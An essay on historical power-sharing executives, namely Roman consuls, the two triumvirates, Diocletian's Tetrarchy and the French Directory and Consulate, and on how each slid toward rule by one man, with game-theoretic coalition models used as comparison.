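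A proconsul usually had no equal in his province and no tribune nearby to veto his orders. Although two consuls shared the highest office, the Romans increasingly put their armies under single commanders. When two commanders had to cooperate, the results could be terrible. In 105 BC the consul Mallius, whose family had never produced a consul, faced German tribes in southern Gaul alongside the proconsul Caepio, a nobleman who refused to submit to him. The Germans destroyed both armies. Rosenstein cites this as a case where social standing overrode the rule that a consul outranked a proconsul.

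The voters turned to Gaius Marius this time rather than asking for a dictator. He had been consul in 107 BC, and they elected him again for every year from 104 to 100 despite the ban on second consulships. He had a different lawful colleague each year. This was a fairly pure case of drift toward one-person rule, because the two-man office continued unchanged while one man accumulated experience, reputation and loyal officers.

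Marius had also enlisted volunteers who owned no property. Historians disagree about how new this was, since the Romans had probably lowered the property requirement before. But the state had no regular scheme for rewarding discharged soldiers, so a poor man who wanted land after his service had to hope his general was powerful enough to get it for him.

In 88 BC the consul Lucius Cornelius Sulla was about to lead an army against Mithridates, a king in Asia Minor, when a tribune had the assembly transfer the command to Marius. When Sulla told his soldiers, they stoned the officers sent to take over and urged him to march on Rome. Nearly all his senior officers deserted him, but his troops followed him into the city. His fellow consul, Quintus Pompeius Rufus, who might have vetoed the march, joined it.

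Pompeius Rufus then went to take command of another army, whose general was a distant relative. Although he was a consul with a lawful appointment, the soldiers murdered him and kept their old general.

The consuls of 87 BC, Octavius and Cinna, quarreled over the voting rights of new citizens. Octavius drove Cinna out of Rome after fighting in the streets, and the Senate stripped Cinna of his office. Cinna raised an army, joined forces with Marius and captured the city, and their men killed Octavius. In 82 BC, after another civil war, Sulla had himself made dictator with no time limit and the task of restoring the state. He eventually resigned, but he had removed the time limit that had made the office safe, and Caesar later became dictator for life.

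After about 80 BC, consuls typically stayed in Rome for most or all of their year and took provinces afterwards. Scholars long credited this change to a law of Sulla's, but Pina Polo accepts the case that the law never existed. According to a review of his book in BMCR (2011), he suggests that repeated unrest had made the Senate want the consuls nearby. Staying in Rome left the consuls with little military force of their own, while proconsuls commanded legions elsewhere. Voters also granted commands that overlapped with other commanders' provinces, such as the one they gave Pompey against the pirates in 67 BC.

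### Bibulus's omens and Pompey's empty chair

Gaius Julius Caesar and Marcus Calpurnius Bibulus were consuls in 59 BC and disliked each other. Caesar had a private pact with Pompey and Crassus, and many of Pompey's veterans were in the city waiting for land. When Caesar brought a bill to the assembly to give them land, Bibulus came to the Forum to forbid it. The crowd emptied a basket of dung over his head and smashed the fasces of his attendants. The next day he appealed to the Senate, but no senator was willing to act.

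Bibulus spent the rest of his year as consul at home, issuing edicts. He announced that he was watching the sky for omens, which under Roman religious law should have prevented the assembly from doing business. Caesar's supporters could answer that such an announcement had to be made in person, which Bibulus could not safely do. The assembly kept meeting. People joked that the year's events had happened in the consulship of Julius and Caesar, rather than Bibulus and Caesar.

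Bibulus had the same right to object as any earlier consul, but he had nobody who would make Caesar respect it. His objections gave Caesar's enemies grounds for calling the laws invalid, but they could use them only by bringing Caesar to trial after he left office. Caesar avoided this by going almost directly from the consulship to a five-year command in Gaul, which protected him from prosecution as the consulship had. The assembly later renewed the command for another five years.

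Bribery and riots prevented elections for 52 BC, so the year began with no consuls. In January a gang killed the popular politician Clodius, and his supporters burned down the Senate house along with his body. Many people wanted Pompey as dictator, but the Senate had feared that title since Sulla held it. Pompey's opponent Bibulus proposed making him consul without a colleague, and even Cato, a stubborn defender of the old constitution, agreed that any government was better than none.

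Pompey had last been consul only three years before, and he was also governor of Spain, which he ruled through deputies. He brought in troops, restored order and had the rioters tried. After some months he took his new father-in-law, Metellus Scipio, as his colleague. He left the consulship when the year ended, as the rules required, but he kept Spain and its legions.

### Did the office fail, or did others go around it?

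Much of the evidence suggests that ambitious men bypassed the consulship. When Caesar invaded Italy in January 49 BC, he was a proconsul with about ten legions. Both consuls opposed him, so they were not deadlocked and neither had usurped the other's power. But they fled, because the only general who could fight for them was Pompey, and his best troops were in Spain. No veto or alternation of power between two men in Rome could have made up for the lack of troops. The Senate and the assembly had themselves created the great military commands, for reasons that often seemed good at the time.

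But in 88, 87 and 59 BC the trouble came from the consuls themselves. In 88 they agreed to march on Rome, in 87 they went to war with each other, and in 59 one ignored the other. With only two consuls, any of these could happen easily. The veto had worked while the people around the consuls, especially senators and soldiers, expected a magistrate to obey it and might ruin him if he did not. Because consuls had separate assignments and short terms, they also seldom needed the veto to settle anything important.

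By the end of the Republic, the threat of prosecution may even have made things worse. It restrained consuls who expected to return to private life, but it gave a commander with an army a reason to keep it. Caesar wanted to stand for a second consulship without first giving up his command, and a common explanation is that his enemies planned to try him while he was out of office. Some modern historians doubt that a trial was likely and think he cared more about his honour and his right to stand. On either view, the rules required him to give up his army before he knew what would happen to him.

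By the time of Augustus, Caesar's adopted son, one man held the supreme command. According to Rosenstein's summary of Vervaet's account, Augustus could intervene in any province after 27 BC, including those the Senate nominally controlled. The consulship survived as an honour in Rome and Constantinople until AD 541, though for most of that time the emperor chose the consuls.

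## Roman triumvirates and the college of four emperors

Twice in the last decades of the Roman Republic, three men agreed to control the state together, and each time one of them ended up ruling alone. From about 60 BC Caesar, Pompey and Crassus had a private pact to help one another, which created no new office. In 43 BC a law made Octavian (the future Augustus), Mark Antony and Lepidus joint rulers for five years. Modern books call these the First and Second Triumvirates, names that date from the seventeenth century, but only the second was a collegial executive. More than three centuries later the emperor Diocletian divided power among four emperors. Their successors fought one another until Constantine ruled alone in 324.

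### A private pact

By 60 BC Pompey, Crassus and Caesar each wanted something that opponents in the Senate were blocking. Pompey, who had conquered much of the Near East and disbanded his army, could not get land for his veterans or approval for the settlements he had made there. Crassus, one of the richest men in Rome, wanted relief for companies that had bid too much for the right to collect taxes in Asia. Caesar had large debts and the least standing of the three, and he wanted a consulship followed by a big military command. Pompey and Crassus disliked each other, so Caesar brought them together. According to the Roman biographer Suetonius, the three agreed to allow nothing in public affairs that displeased any of them. This gave each man a veto, but only as long as the others kept their promises.

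As consul in 59 BC, Caesar got his partners most of what they wanted, over the objections of his colleague Bibulus. Pompey married Caesar's daughter Julia. A tribune's law then gave Caesar command of northern Italy and Illyricum, across the Adriatic, with three legions for five years, and the Senate added the Roman part of Gaul beyond the Alps and a fourth legion. Caesar was now the only partner with an army. Pompey and Crassus stayed in Rome and began quarrelling again. In 56 BC, when a candidate for the consulship threatened to take away his command, Caesar met Crassus at Ravenna and Pompey at Luca to renew the pact.

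The new bargain made the partners more equal. Caesar sent soldiers home on leave to help elect Pompey and Crassus as consuls for 55 BC. Once in office, they got five-year commands, Pompey in Spain and Crassus in Syria, and extended Caesar's command in Gaul by another five years.

Julia died in childbirth in 54 BC. Caesar offered his great-niece Octavia to Pompey as a wife, but Pompey declined. Crassus had meanwhile gone east to conquer the Parthian Empire. In June 53 BC Parthian horse archers surrounded his army near Carrhae, in what is now southern Turkey. About 20,000 Romans died and 10,000 became prisoners, and the Parthians killed Crassus when he went to discuss terms.

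The poet Lucan, writing a century later, compared Crassus to an isthmus that keeps two seas from crashing together. Caesar and Pompey did not fall out immediately after Crassus died, and in 52 BC Pompey supported a law that let Caesar stand for consul without coming to Rome. They later fell out over when and on what terms Caesar would give up his army. In 50 BC the Senate asked each man for a legion to fight the Parthians. Pompey offered one that he had earlier lent to Caesar, so Caesar lost two legions, and both stayed in Italy for Pompey to use. That December the senators voted by 370 to 22 that both men should disarm, but they had no troops to enforce the decision, and neither man would disarm first. The consul Marcellus ignored the vote and asked Pompey to defend the state. Caesar invaded Italy a month later. In 48 BC he defeated Pompey at Pharsalus in Greece. Pompey fled to Egypt, where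 the king's advisers had him killed.

### Three men with a law behind them

Caesar's murder in March 44 BC left several commanders competing for his soldiers, who looked to their generals for pay and land. Antony was consul. Octavian, Caesar's eighteen-year-old great-nephew and adopted heir, used Caesar's name to recruit veterans. Lepidus governed southern Gaul and part of Spain. In April 43 BC the Senate's forces, with Octavian's help, defeated Antony at Mutina in northern Italy, but both consuls died in the campaign. Octavian then marched on Rome and made himself consul, while Antony escaped to Gaul, where Lepidus's army welcomed him and Lepidus joined him. The soldiers did not want to fight other followers of Caesar, and with their encouragement the three leaders met that autumn on a river island near modern Bologna.

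Antony, Octavian and Lepidus chose one another for the new office of triumvir and had a friendly tribune pass the law that created it, the *lex Titia*, on 27 November 43 BC. They could make and repeal laws, execute citizens without trial or appeal, and appoint all magistrates and governors. Consuls still took office every year, but they owed their posts to the triumvirs. The three made decisions by bargaining with one another, and no court or assembly could punish them.

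One of the triumvirs' first joint acts was to publish a list of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. It probably had about 300 names. Each triumvir wanted to protect his own friends and relatives, but gave some of them up in exchange for names that he wanted on the list. Octavian gave up the orator Cicero, who had championed him in the Senate. Antony gave up an uncle and Lepidus a brother, though both men survived. The need for everybody's consent might have saved lives, but the triumvirs used their consent to bargain for the deaths they wanted.

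Antony, Octavian and Lepidus divided only the western provinces among themselves, since Caesar's assassins Brutus and Cassius held the East. The triumvirs redrew the division twice in the next three years.

| | November 43 BC | After Philippi, 42 BC | After Brundisium, 40 BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antony | Northern Italy, most of Gaul | All of Gaul, the East | The East |
| Octavian | Africa, Sicily, Sardinia | Spain, Sicily, Sardinia | Spain, all of Gaul, Illyricum |
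| Lepidus | Southern Gaul, Spain | Africa (promised) | Africa |

Octavian's islands were worth little to him, because Pompey's son Sextus had a strong fleet and soon controlled them.

Lepidus was the first to lose power. According to Appian, he kept three of his ten legions to guard Italy and gave the other seven to his colleagues, so that each of them could lead twenty against Brutus and Cassius. Antony and Octavian won that war at Philippi, in northern Greece, and Antony got most of the credit. They then accused Lepidus of secret dealings with Sextus and took Spain and southern Gaul from him, which he no longer had the troops to prevent.

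In 41 BC Antony's wife Fulvia and his brother Lucius raised a revolt against Octavian in Italy, where he was confiscating land for veterans. Octavian, who had married Fulvia's daughter Clodia to seal the original agreement, sent her back to her mother and put down the revolt. When Antony's governor in Gaul died of natural causes the next summer, Octavian took over the province and about eleven legions. Antony sailed back and besieged the port of Brundisium. The soldiers on both sides pressed their leaders to make peace, as they had in 43 BC. Fulvia had just died, so Antony married Octavian's sister Octavia, whom Caesar had once offered to Pompey.

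The triumvirs' five years ran out at the end of 38 BC, but none of them stepped down. In 37 BC Antony and Octavian met at Tarentum, where Octavia helped them reach an agreement. Antony would lend 120 ships for the war against Sextus, and Octavian would send 20,000 men to fight the Parthians. They also had the triumvirate renewed for another five years. Antony handed over his ships, but Octavian did not send the soldiers. Two years later he sent Octavia east with 2,000 men and an offer to return about half of the ships.

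Octavian and Lepidus invaded Sicily together in 36 BC. After Octavian's admiral Agrippa destroyed Sextus's fleet, many of Sextus's soldiers surrendered to Lepidus, giving him about twenty-two legions. Lepidus demanded Sicily and tried to win over some of Octavian's men. Octavian walked into Lepidus's camp with a small escort and appealed to the troops, who deserted Lepidus within days. Octavian took away Lepidus's office and provinces but let him live in retirement and keep his title as Rome's chief priest.

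That same year Antony lost about a third of his army in a failed invasion of Parthian territory. He depended more and more on Cleopatra, the queen of Egypt, and in 34 BC he gave royal titles and eastern lands to her children. Octavian told Italians that a foreign queen controlled Antony. The triumvirate's second term expired at the end of 33 BC. After one of the new consuls denounced Octavian, Octavian brought armed men into the Senate, and both consuls fled to Antony with several hundred senators. Antony divorced Octavia. Octavian had the people of Italy swear loyalty to him personally, then declared war on Cleopatra alone to avoid appearing to start another civil war. His fleet won at Actium, off western Greece, on 2 September 31 BC. Antony and Cleopatra killed themselves in Alexandria the following summer.

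The Second Triumvirate formally lasted about ten years, but Antony, Octavian and Lepidus all had a real share of power for perhaps only the first year, until the Battle of Philippi. After that Antony and Octavian made the important decisions, although Lepidus kept his title until 36 BC.

### Why three might be safer than two

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled groups like these in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Their model begins with several members of differing strength and no leader, whereas Milan Svolik's better-known model begins with a ruler and his allies. Any alliance with more than half of the group's total strength is certain to succeed if it tries to remove everyone else. The survivors share the benefits of power in proportion to their strength. They can then turn on one another in the same way, because no promise to stop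 is binding, and every member can foresee all of this.

Working backwards shows who survives. If only two members of unequal strength are left, the stronger removes the weaker. Suppose there are three, with strengths of 3, 4 and 5.

| Possible alliance | Strength against the third member | What happens next | Who refuses to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 7 against 5 | 4 removes 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 against 4 | 5 removes 3 | 3 |
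| 4 and 5 | 9 against 3 | 5 removes 4 | 4 |

When three members with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 share power, the weakest gets a quarter of the benefits. His share would rise to 43 per cent if he and the middle member removed the strongest, but he knows that the middle member would then remove him. The strongest cannot remove the other two alone, because their combined strength is 7. All three therefore stay in power. The same reasoning applies to any three members of different strengths, as long as the strongest is weaker than the other two combined.

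If the strongest grows from 5 to 8, he has more than half of the total of 15. Neither of the other two would ally with him, but he no longer needs an ally, so he removes them both and rules alone.

Equal strength is dangerous in this model. Suppose the strengths are 4, 4 and 5. The two weaker members can remove the third, and afterwards neither can remove the other. Each one's share of the benefits rises from 31 to 50 per cent. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) gives a similar example. Three people with the same formal authority may therefore be less safe if they also have the same number of soldiers.

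The model also implies that a pair of unequal rulers can never last, yet Sparta had two kings and Rome two consuls for centuries. In both states, people outside the office could punish a member who attacked his colleague. The model leaves out such people and is meant for groups whose members have only one another to fear, which fairly describes the triumvirs.

Real people also fail to look as far ahead as the model assumes. In a laboratory experiment at the University of Hawaii, 132 students played a version of this game for money, with strengths of 20, 35 and 45. According to the model, all three players should always survive. All three survived in about 30 per cent of the early games and 40 per cent of the later ones. Students who drew the lowest strength accepted an alliance with a stronger player about half the time, although that player could then remove them.

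#### How well the triumvirates fit

The private pact fits the model in outline. After the meeting at Luca, each partner had his own army, and no one was clearly stronger than the other two together. The pact held until one of them died, and then the remaining two fought. But Crassus died in a foreign war he had chosen to fight, while in the model a member disappears only when the others remove him. The model also does not explain the three and a half years of peace between Carrhae and Caesar's invasion. Caesar and Pompey fought partly because each thought he had a good chance of winning. If everyone had known in 49 BC who would win, the loser would have done better to make terms.

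The legal triumvirate fits the model less well. By 36 BC Antony and Octavian were roughly matched and Lepidus was much weaker. Under the model, the slightly weaker of the two should have protected Lepidus, because he himself would be the next target. Antony did nothing, although he was campaigning beyond Armenia and could hardly have helped. A bigger problem is that the model treats strength as permanent. Lepidus had about twenty-two legions and soon afterwards lost them all without a battle, because the soldiers chose whom to follow. Soldiers had also prevented a war in 40 BC that Antony, Octavian or both might have been willing to fight.

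In Polborn and Polborn's own model, the three members have fixed strengths, but the result of a fight is uncertain. In one version, an attacking side of strength a beats a defending side of strength d with probability a² / (a² + d²). Raising the exponent above 2 makes the stronger side more likely to win.

This change is enough to break up the group of 3, 4 and 5. If 4 and 5 attack 3 together, they win 90 per cent of the time. They then fight each other, and 4 wins 39 per cent of the time. His chance of ruling alone is therefore 35 per cent, slightly better than the third of the benefits he gets in peace. The strongest member gains much more, so both agree to attack, knowing they will fight each other later. Polborn and Polborn find that stable trios are generally rare and require substantial differences in strength, and fights that are neither too predictable nor too random.

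They also describe a case where two strong members are closely matched and the third is much weaker. The strongest attacks the weakest, and the other strong member stays out because joining in would mean risking his life in two fights instead of one. They think this matches the fall of Lepidus quite well. The order of events does match, but the comparison depends on treating Antony's absence as a choice and treating the loss of Lepidus's soldiers, who deserted him, as a lost fight.

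One variation of the model may be closer to what happened. With strengths of 1, 4 and 5, and a suitable exponent, all three members keep the peace if war destroys nothing. If battles destroy part of what the winner gets, the strongest attacks the weakest, and the middle member allows it because a war between the two survivors would be so destructive that both expect to avoid it. Antony may well have reasoned this way in 36 BC, since he and Octavian had already backed away from one war and renewed their agreement. The peace between them lasted about four more years.

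### Diocletian's four emperors

Groups of four can also be stable in the model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin. If the members have strengths of 20, 11, 7 and 3, nobody dares to join the strongest, because he would remove his partners afterwards. The other three could beat him by 21 to 20, but then the member with 11 would remove the other two. By contrast, the four emperors who ruled Rome from 293 kept the peace because one of them had appointed the others and they obeyed him.

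Diocletian came to power in 284, after half a century in which soldiers had murdered most of the emperors. A single emperor could not be on every frontier, and troops who won a war under another general might proclaim that general emperor. In 286 Diocletian shared his title, Augustus, with his old comrade Maximian and put him in charge of the West. In 293 they added two junior emperors with the title of Caesar. Galerius served under Diocletian in the East and married his daughter. Constantius served under Maximian and married his daughter or stepdaughter. Historians call the arrangement the Tetrarchy, from the Greek for "rule of four".

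Each of the four had his own army and court and a region to defend. They recovered Britain and Egypt from usurpers and won a major war against Persia. None of them fought another for twelve years. They were never fully equal, since the Caesars ranked below the Augusti, and Maximian, though an Augustus himself, usually deferred to Diocletian.

On 1 May 305 Diocletian, who had been seriously ill, became the first emperor to retire voluntarily. He persuaded a reluctant Maximian to step down on the same day. Historians disagree about whether he had planned this since 293. The two Caesars, Constantius and Galerius, became Augusti, and Severus, a friend of Galerius, and Maximinus Daia, Galerius's nephew, replaced them as Caesars. Many people had expected the new Caesars to be Constantine, the son of Constantius, and Maxentius, the son of Maximian. The Christian writer Lactantius, who hated Galerius,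 says that Galerius bullied Diocletian into choosing Severus and Maximinus. Either way, Galerius could now count on two of his three colleagues.

The new order lasted less than fifteen months. Constantius died at York in July 306, and his soldiers proclaimed Constantine emperor. Galerius did not want to fight Constantine, so he recognised him as a Caesar and promoted Severus to Augustus. In October the imperial guard in Rome proclaimed Maxentius, who called his father Maximian out of retirement. Severus marched on the city with an army that Maximian had commanded for years. Most of the soldiers went over to Maximian, and Severus surrendered and later died as a prisoner.

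In 308 Galerius asked Diocletian to help settle the dispute at a conference at Carnuntum, on the Danube. In a later story, Maximian urges Diocletian to take power again, and Diocletian replies that nobody who had seen the cabbages he was growing would suggest it. The conference sent Maximian back into retirement and made a general named Licinius an Augustus. Constantine and Maximinus refused to accept a lower rank, and both were soon using the title Augustus too.

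Diocletian could enforce his succession plan only while he was willing to rule. He left no court or council that could decide who was a lawful emperor, so the decision fell to the armies, and soldiers tended to prefer the sons of commanders they knew. The choices of 305 made this worse by passing over two emperors' grown sons, each of whom had a claim to his father's troops. A more careful selection might have delayed the conflict, but it would still have left four emperors with their own armies and nobody whom all of them had reason to obey.

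Galerius died of disease in 311. The next year Constantine defeated Maxentius outside Rome, and in 313 Licinius married Constantine's half-sister Constantia and defeated Maximinus. The two remaining emperors went to war within a few years, made peace in 317 and fought again in 324, when Constantine won. Constantia persuaded him to spare her husband's life, but he had Licinius executed the following year.

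## The French Directory and the Consulate that replaced it

The Directory, a five-man executive, governed France from November 1795. Unlike Diocletian and his colleagues, the directors had written rules for replacing one another, set out in a constitution of 377 articles. Even so, in September 1797 three of them used the army against the other two. In November 1799 General Napoleon Bonaparte helped overthrow the Directory. Three consuls replaced it, and he soon became the only one with the power to decide.

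### How the directors took and kept office

The National Convention, which had ruled France through its committees during the Terror of 1793–94, wrote the constitution. Its members wanted neither a king nor another Robespierre. They split the legislature into a Council of Five Hundred, which proposed laws, and a Council of 250 Elders, which accepted or rejected them. They gave executive power to five men. CHNM's *Constitution of the Year III (1795)* explains that this arrangement concentrated power while limiting what any one person or faction could do with it.

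Geneacaux's *La Constitution du 5 fructidor an III* describes how directors were chosen. For each vacancy, the Five Hundred drew up a list of ten men by secret ballot, and the Elders picked one of them, also in secret. A director had to be at least forty and could not be a close relative of another director. One left each year and had to wait five years before he could return. The first five took office together, so they drew lots in each of the first four years to decide who would leave.

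The presidency passed to a different director every three months. The president signed documents and kept the seal, but he could not overrule the others. A meeting required at least three directors. The constitution had no article on how they should vote, but in practice they decided by majority, and no director had a veto. A director who disagreed could have his reasons written in the register.

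The directors appointed the generals and decided where to send the armies, but they could not command troops themselves, either in office or for two years afterwards. A general's commission lasted for one campaign unless the directors extended it, and no general could command all the armies at once. The directors needed the Councils' permission to bring troops within about sixty kilometres of where the Councils met. These rules made it hard for a director to become a military ruler, but they also meant that directors who wanted to use force needed a general's cooperation.

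### No lawful way to settle a quarrel

The directors could not veto a law or dissolve the Councils. They could ask the Five Hundred in writing to consider a subject, but could not submit a draft law. The Councils also controlled taxation and chose the commissioners who ran the treasury.

The Councils could not dismiss directors for bad policy, only prosecute them for crimes such as treason, embezzlement or plotting against the constitution. The Five Hundred had to consider a signed accusation at three readings, at least ten days apart, and then give the accused three days to appear. The Elders then had to hold three more readings before sending the accused to a special High Court. Unless the Councils declared the matter urgent, the process took about five weeks, and the director stayed in office throughout. Directors who expected a prosecution therefore had time to call in troops.

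Changing the constitution was even slower. Three times within nine years, the Elders had to propose the change and the Five Hundred had to approve it, with at least three years between proposals. Then a special assembly had to meet, and the voters had to accept its work.

The election timetable made conflict between the Councils and the Directory likely. Each year voters replaced a third of the Councils, while the Councils replaced only one of the five directors. Two elections could change most of the legislature, but replacing a majority of the directors took three years unless one died or resigned.

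### Fructidor: three directors against two

For about eighteen months the directors and the Councils mostly cooperated. A special law had reserved two-thirds of the seats in the first Councils for members of the old Convention. *Parliamentary Innovation and Experimentation in the Legislative Councils of the Directory* (Burgess, 2017) finds that the Councils usually granted the directors' requests, although they quarrelled about money.

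In the spring of 1797 voters filled another third of the Councils' seats, and royalists won in 62 of 98 departments. The Five Hundred chose General Pichegru as its president, although many rightly suspected him of secret dealings with France's enemies. Letourneur, who usually sided with his fellow director Lazare Carnot, was chosen by lot to leave the Directory. The Councils replaced him with François de Barthélemy, whom the royalists supported. The other three directors, Paul Barras, Jean-François Reubell and Louis-Marie de La Revellière-Lépeaux, were committed republicans and still had a majority. If one of them had been chosen to leave instead, the Councils could have lawfully given Carnot's side the majority.

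That summer the Councils pressed for new ministers. Carnot thought Barras had promised to support him, and on 14 July he proposed dismissing the four ministers the Councils most disliked. Barras voted against him. Within twenty minutes the majority had dismissed three ministers the royalists liked and kept the ones they hated most. Around the same time General Hoche moved troops inside the area around Paris that was closed to them. Deputies discussed prosecuting the three directors in the majority, but gave up when Carnot refused to support them and called the troop movement a clerical error.

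The three directors struck on 4 September, or 18 Fructidor in the revolutionary calendar, which also gave the later coups their names. General Augereau, whom Bonaparte had sent from Italy, supplied the soldiers. They occupied the Councils' meeting place and arrested Barthélemy and 53 deputies, whom the directors ordered deported to Guiana. Carnot escaped. A hand-picked group of the remaining deputies then met under military guard and approved the coup. They cancelled the election results in 49 departments, and 177 of the 750 seats were left empty.

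La Revellière-Lépeaux later argued that a royalist majority was about to destroy the Republic and that the constitution gave the directors no legal defence. Burgess replies that 177 seats were far from a majority, that moderate republicans still outnumbered the royalists, and that no royalist coup was imminent. That makes a compromise look possible, but many deputies who were not royalists had helped elect Pichegru and Barthélemy, so the directors could not be sure of their support. Much of the evidence for what happened among the directors comes from the memoirs of Carnot and La Revellière-Lépeaux, who each blamed the other about twenty years later.

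Three of the five directors could decide anything, so the Directory was not deadlocked in 1797. Only the Councils could protect the minority, and the majority purged the Councils on the same day it ousted the other two directors.

### Floréal and Prairial

After Fructidor the directors and the purged Councils worked closely together to control the next elections. The government issued lists of approved candidates. It also encouraged its agents to split local electoral assemblies so that there would be rival results to choose from.

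In the elections of March 1798 voters turned to the Jacobins, the radical republicans. On 11 May (22 Floréal) the sitting Councils, working with the Directory, excluded 106 left-wing deputies before they could take their seats. They needed no soldiers, because the constitution made the legislature the sole judge of whether an election was valid and the newly elected deputies were not due to meet until 20 May. The purge was therefore closer to the letter of the law than Fructidor, although it overrode the voters' choices just as much.

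The next year the Councils moved against the directors. Russian and Austrian armies were driving the French out of Italy, Jacobins had again gained seats, and Reubell had lost his place in the drawing of lots that removed one director a year. The Councils replaced him with Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, a former priest whose 1789 pamphlet had helped launch the Revolution. Sieyès had refused a seat on the first Directory, and he joined it now intending to abolish it and bring in a different constitution.

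On 16 June 1799 the Five Hundred moved against the director Jean-Baptiste Treilhard. The constitution required a year's wait between leaving the legislature and joining the Directory, and the Councils had elected him a few days too early. Thirteen months after electing him, they acted on the mistake and replaced him with Louis Gohier, a Jacobin. Two days later, on 30 Prairial, they forced La Revellière-Lépeaux and Philippe-Antoine Merlin de Douai to resign. *Napoleon’s Rise to Power* (Rapport, 1998) reports that General Joubert, an ally of Sieyès, had hinted that he would send in troops if they refused. Barras, the last of the original five directors still in office, had sided with Sieyès.

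The Councils had removed three of the five directors in three days, and every deputy had kept his seat. Sieyès's ally Pierre Roger-Ducos and a Jacobin general, Jean-François Moulin, filled the other two places.

### Sieyès looks for a general

Sieyès wanted a stronger executive but did not want to wait years for a lawful amendment. He planned to persuade the directors to resign and then have an army officer frighten the Councils into appointing a commission to write a new constitution. His first choice, Joubert, died in battle in August, and General Moreau hesitated. Bonaparte, who had left his army in Egypt, landed in the south of France on 9 October. An army contractor advanced two million francs to pay for the coup.

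Early on 9 November (18 Brumaire), Sieyès's friends among the Elders told the others that the Jacobins were plotting against the Republic. The constitution allowed the Elders to move the legislature to another town, and they ordered it to Saint-Cloud, outside Paris. They also put Bonaparte in charge of the troops protecting the legislature, although only the Directory had the power to appoint generals.

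Sieyès and Roger-Ducos resigned. Barras signed his resignation after seeing soldiers in the garden, and the former foreign minister Talleyrand kept the money he had brought to bribe Barras. That left Gohier and Moulin, one short of the three directors the executive needed to meet. Both refused to resign, so General Moreau, who had joined the plot, held Gohier prisoner, but Moulin escaped.

At Saint-Cloud the next day, Bonaparte grew impatient with the deputies and went in to hurry them. When one of the Elders mentioned the constitution, he replied, "You yourselves have destroyed it", and listed Fructidor, Floréal and Prairial. In the Five Hundred, angry deputies jostled him and called for a vote to outlaw him. His brother Lucien, the council's president, went outside and told its guards that deputies with daggers were terrorising the rest. Grenadiers then cleared the hall, and some deputies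 climbed out of the windows.

The coup removed all five directors and closed both Councils. The victors expelled about sixty deputies, and Rapport says they exiled twenty Jacobins. The few dozen deputies who stayed on to help write a constitution approved Sieyès, Roger-Ducos and Bonaparte as provisional consuls. Sieyès had expected Bonaparte to settle for a share of power, but the coup had nearly failed and Bonaparte's soldiers had rescued it.

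### Three consuls and one decision

The provisional consuls, who took their title from the Roman Republic, were supposed to be equals. When they discussed who should preside, Roger-Ducos said the chair was Bonaparte's by right. Sieyès proposed that each consul in the permanent government should be independent in his own area. Bonaparte rejected this, and the constitution of 13 December 1799 followed his wishes, ending the formally equal consulship after about five weeks.

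The new constitution of the Year VIII named three consuls and put Bonaparte first. He alone appointed and dismissed ministers, ambassadors, army officers and local administrators. The second and third consuls, Jean-Jacques-Régis de Cambacérès and Charles-François Lebrun, each received three-tenths of his salary and gave advice on most other government business. They signed a register to record their presence and could add their opinions to it, after which the First Consul's decision was enough. An outvoted director had also been able to record his objections, but he could hope to win the next vote, whereas Cambacérès and Lebrun had no vote.

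Bonaparte still could not make war or peace alone, and the legislature sometimes opposed him. Sieyès turned down the second consulship because he refused to be Bonaparte's "aide-de-camp", but he accepted a place in the new Senate, which he helped to fill. The Senate was meant to guard the constitution. Under a rule reproduced by UNJF, a French law-teaching network, it was to choose new members from candidates proposed by the legislature, the First Consul and a debating chamber called the Tribunate. But Bonaparte used the Senate to bypass the legislature, because its decrees could interpret and change the constitution. Velley, in *Une constitution trop « vivante » ?*, describes how he used it to revise the constitution and then to distort it.

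In 1802, after a popular vote, the Senate proclaimed Bonaparte consul for life. A further decree gave Cambacérès and Lebrun their posts for life too, and let the First Consul propose their successors to the Senate. He could now also nominate his own successor. In 1804 another decree made him emperor, and Cambacérès and Lebrun became dignitaries of his court.

Historians disagree about how much changed in 1804. The legal historian Jacques Godechot thought the empire was more absolute than Louis XIV's monarchy. A UNJF course presents another view, that one man had held all the power since 1799 and the later decrees merely adjusted his regime. The second view is more convincing for the consuls as a group. There was hardly any drift toward one-person rule after December 1799, because the written rules already let one member decide. The other two consuls may have made Bonaparte's position easier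 to accept, since many republicans still distrusted rule by one man.

### Were five directors the problem?

The historian Martyn Lyons blamed the constitution. Burgess quotes him as writing that a Directory facing a hostile legislature "could only reply by unconstitutional methods". Georges Lefebvre had earlier made much the same case. Burgess accepts that the flaw was real but points out that the same rules produced very little conflict in the first eighteen months. He also thinks the closer cooperation after Fructidor was the beginning of a workable parliamentary system. But the early cooperation depended on a law that had packed the Councils with the directors' friends, and the later cooperation depended on a purge, so neither period shows how the constitution would have worked with a freely elected legislature.

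Annual elections made the flaw worse. Deputies or directors were removed within six months after each of the elections of 1797, 1798 and 1799. Less frequent elections would have given the two sides more time to bargain, but would not have won over the many voters who wanted peace or the return of their priests.

Howard G. Brown, a historian of the period's political violence, puts more weight on repression and war. In a 1999 essay he argues that the end of representative democracy began with Fructidor, rather than Brumaire, and was complete with the life consulate of 1802. After Fructidor, military commissions tried at least a thousand people as illegally returned émigrés and executed 275 of them. By Brumaire, more than 200 towns and villages were under a form of martial law. Brown calls the result "liberal authoritarianism", in which supporters of legal rights accepted heavy use of force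 to protect the social order. On this view, Bonaparte took over a state that had already stopped respecting elections.

Jainchill's *Reimagining Politics after the Terror* studies what the republican elite of these years believed. Its chapter on the new regime is titled "Liberal Authoritarianism and the Constitution of the Year VIII." If men like Sieyès had lost faith in elections before Bonaparte came home, a better-designed executive might not have saved the Directory. The Directory's reputation for hopeless weakness also calls for some caution, because *Le Directoire*, a French study, traces it to Bonaparte, who began accusing the directors of ruining France as soon as he had overthrown them.

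War gave the generals their influence. Bonaparte's victories brought in money and prestige, and in October 1797 the directors, who had just used his soldiers, felt obliged to accept a peace with Austria that suited him better than it suited them. He had sent a subordinate to Paris that year, but in November 1799 he commanded the troops there himself. The constitution's ban on directors commanding soldiers worked as intended, since no director ever seized power with an army, but the constitution had no rule that could make a general refuse when politicians asked him to break the law.

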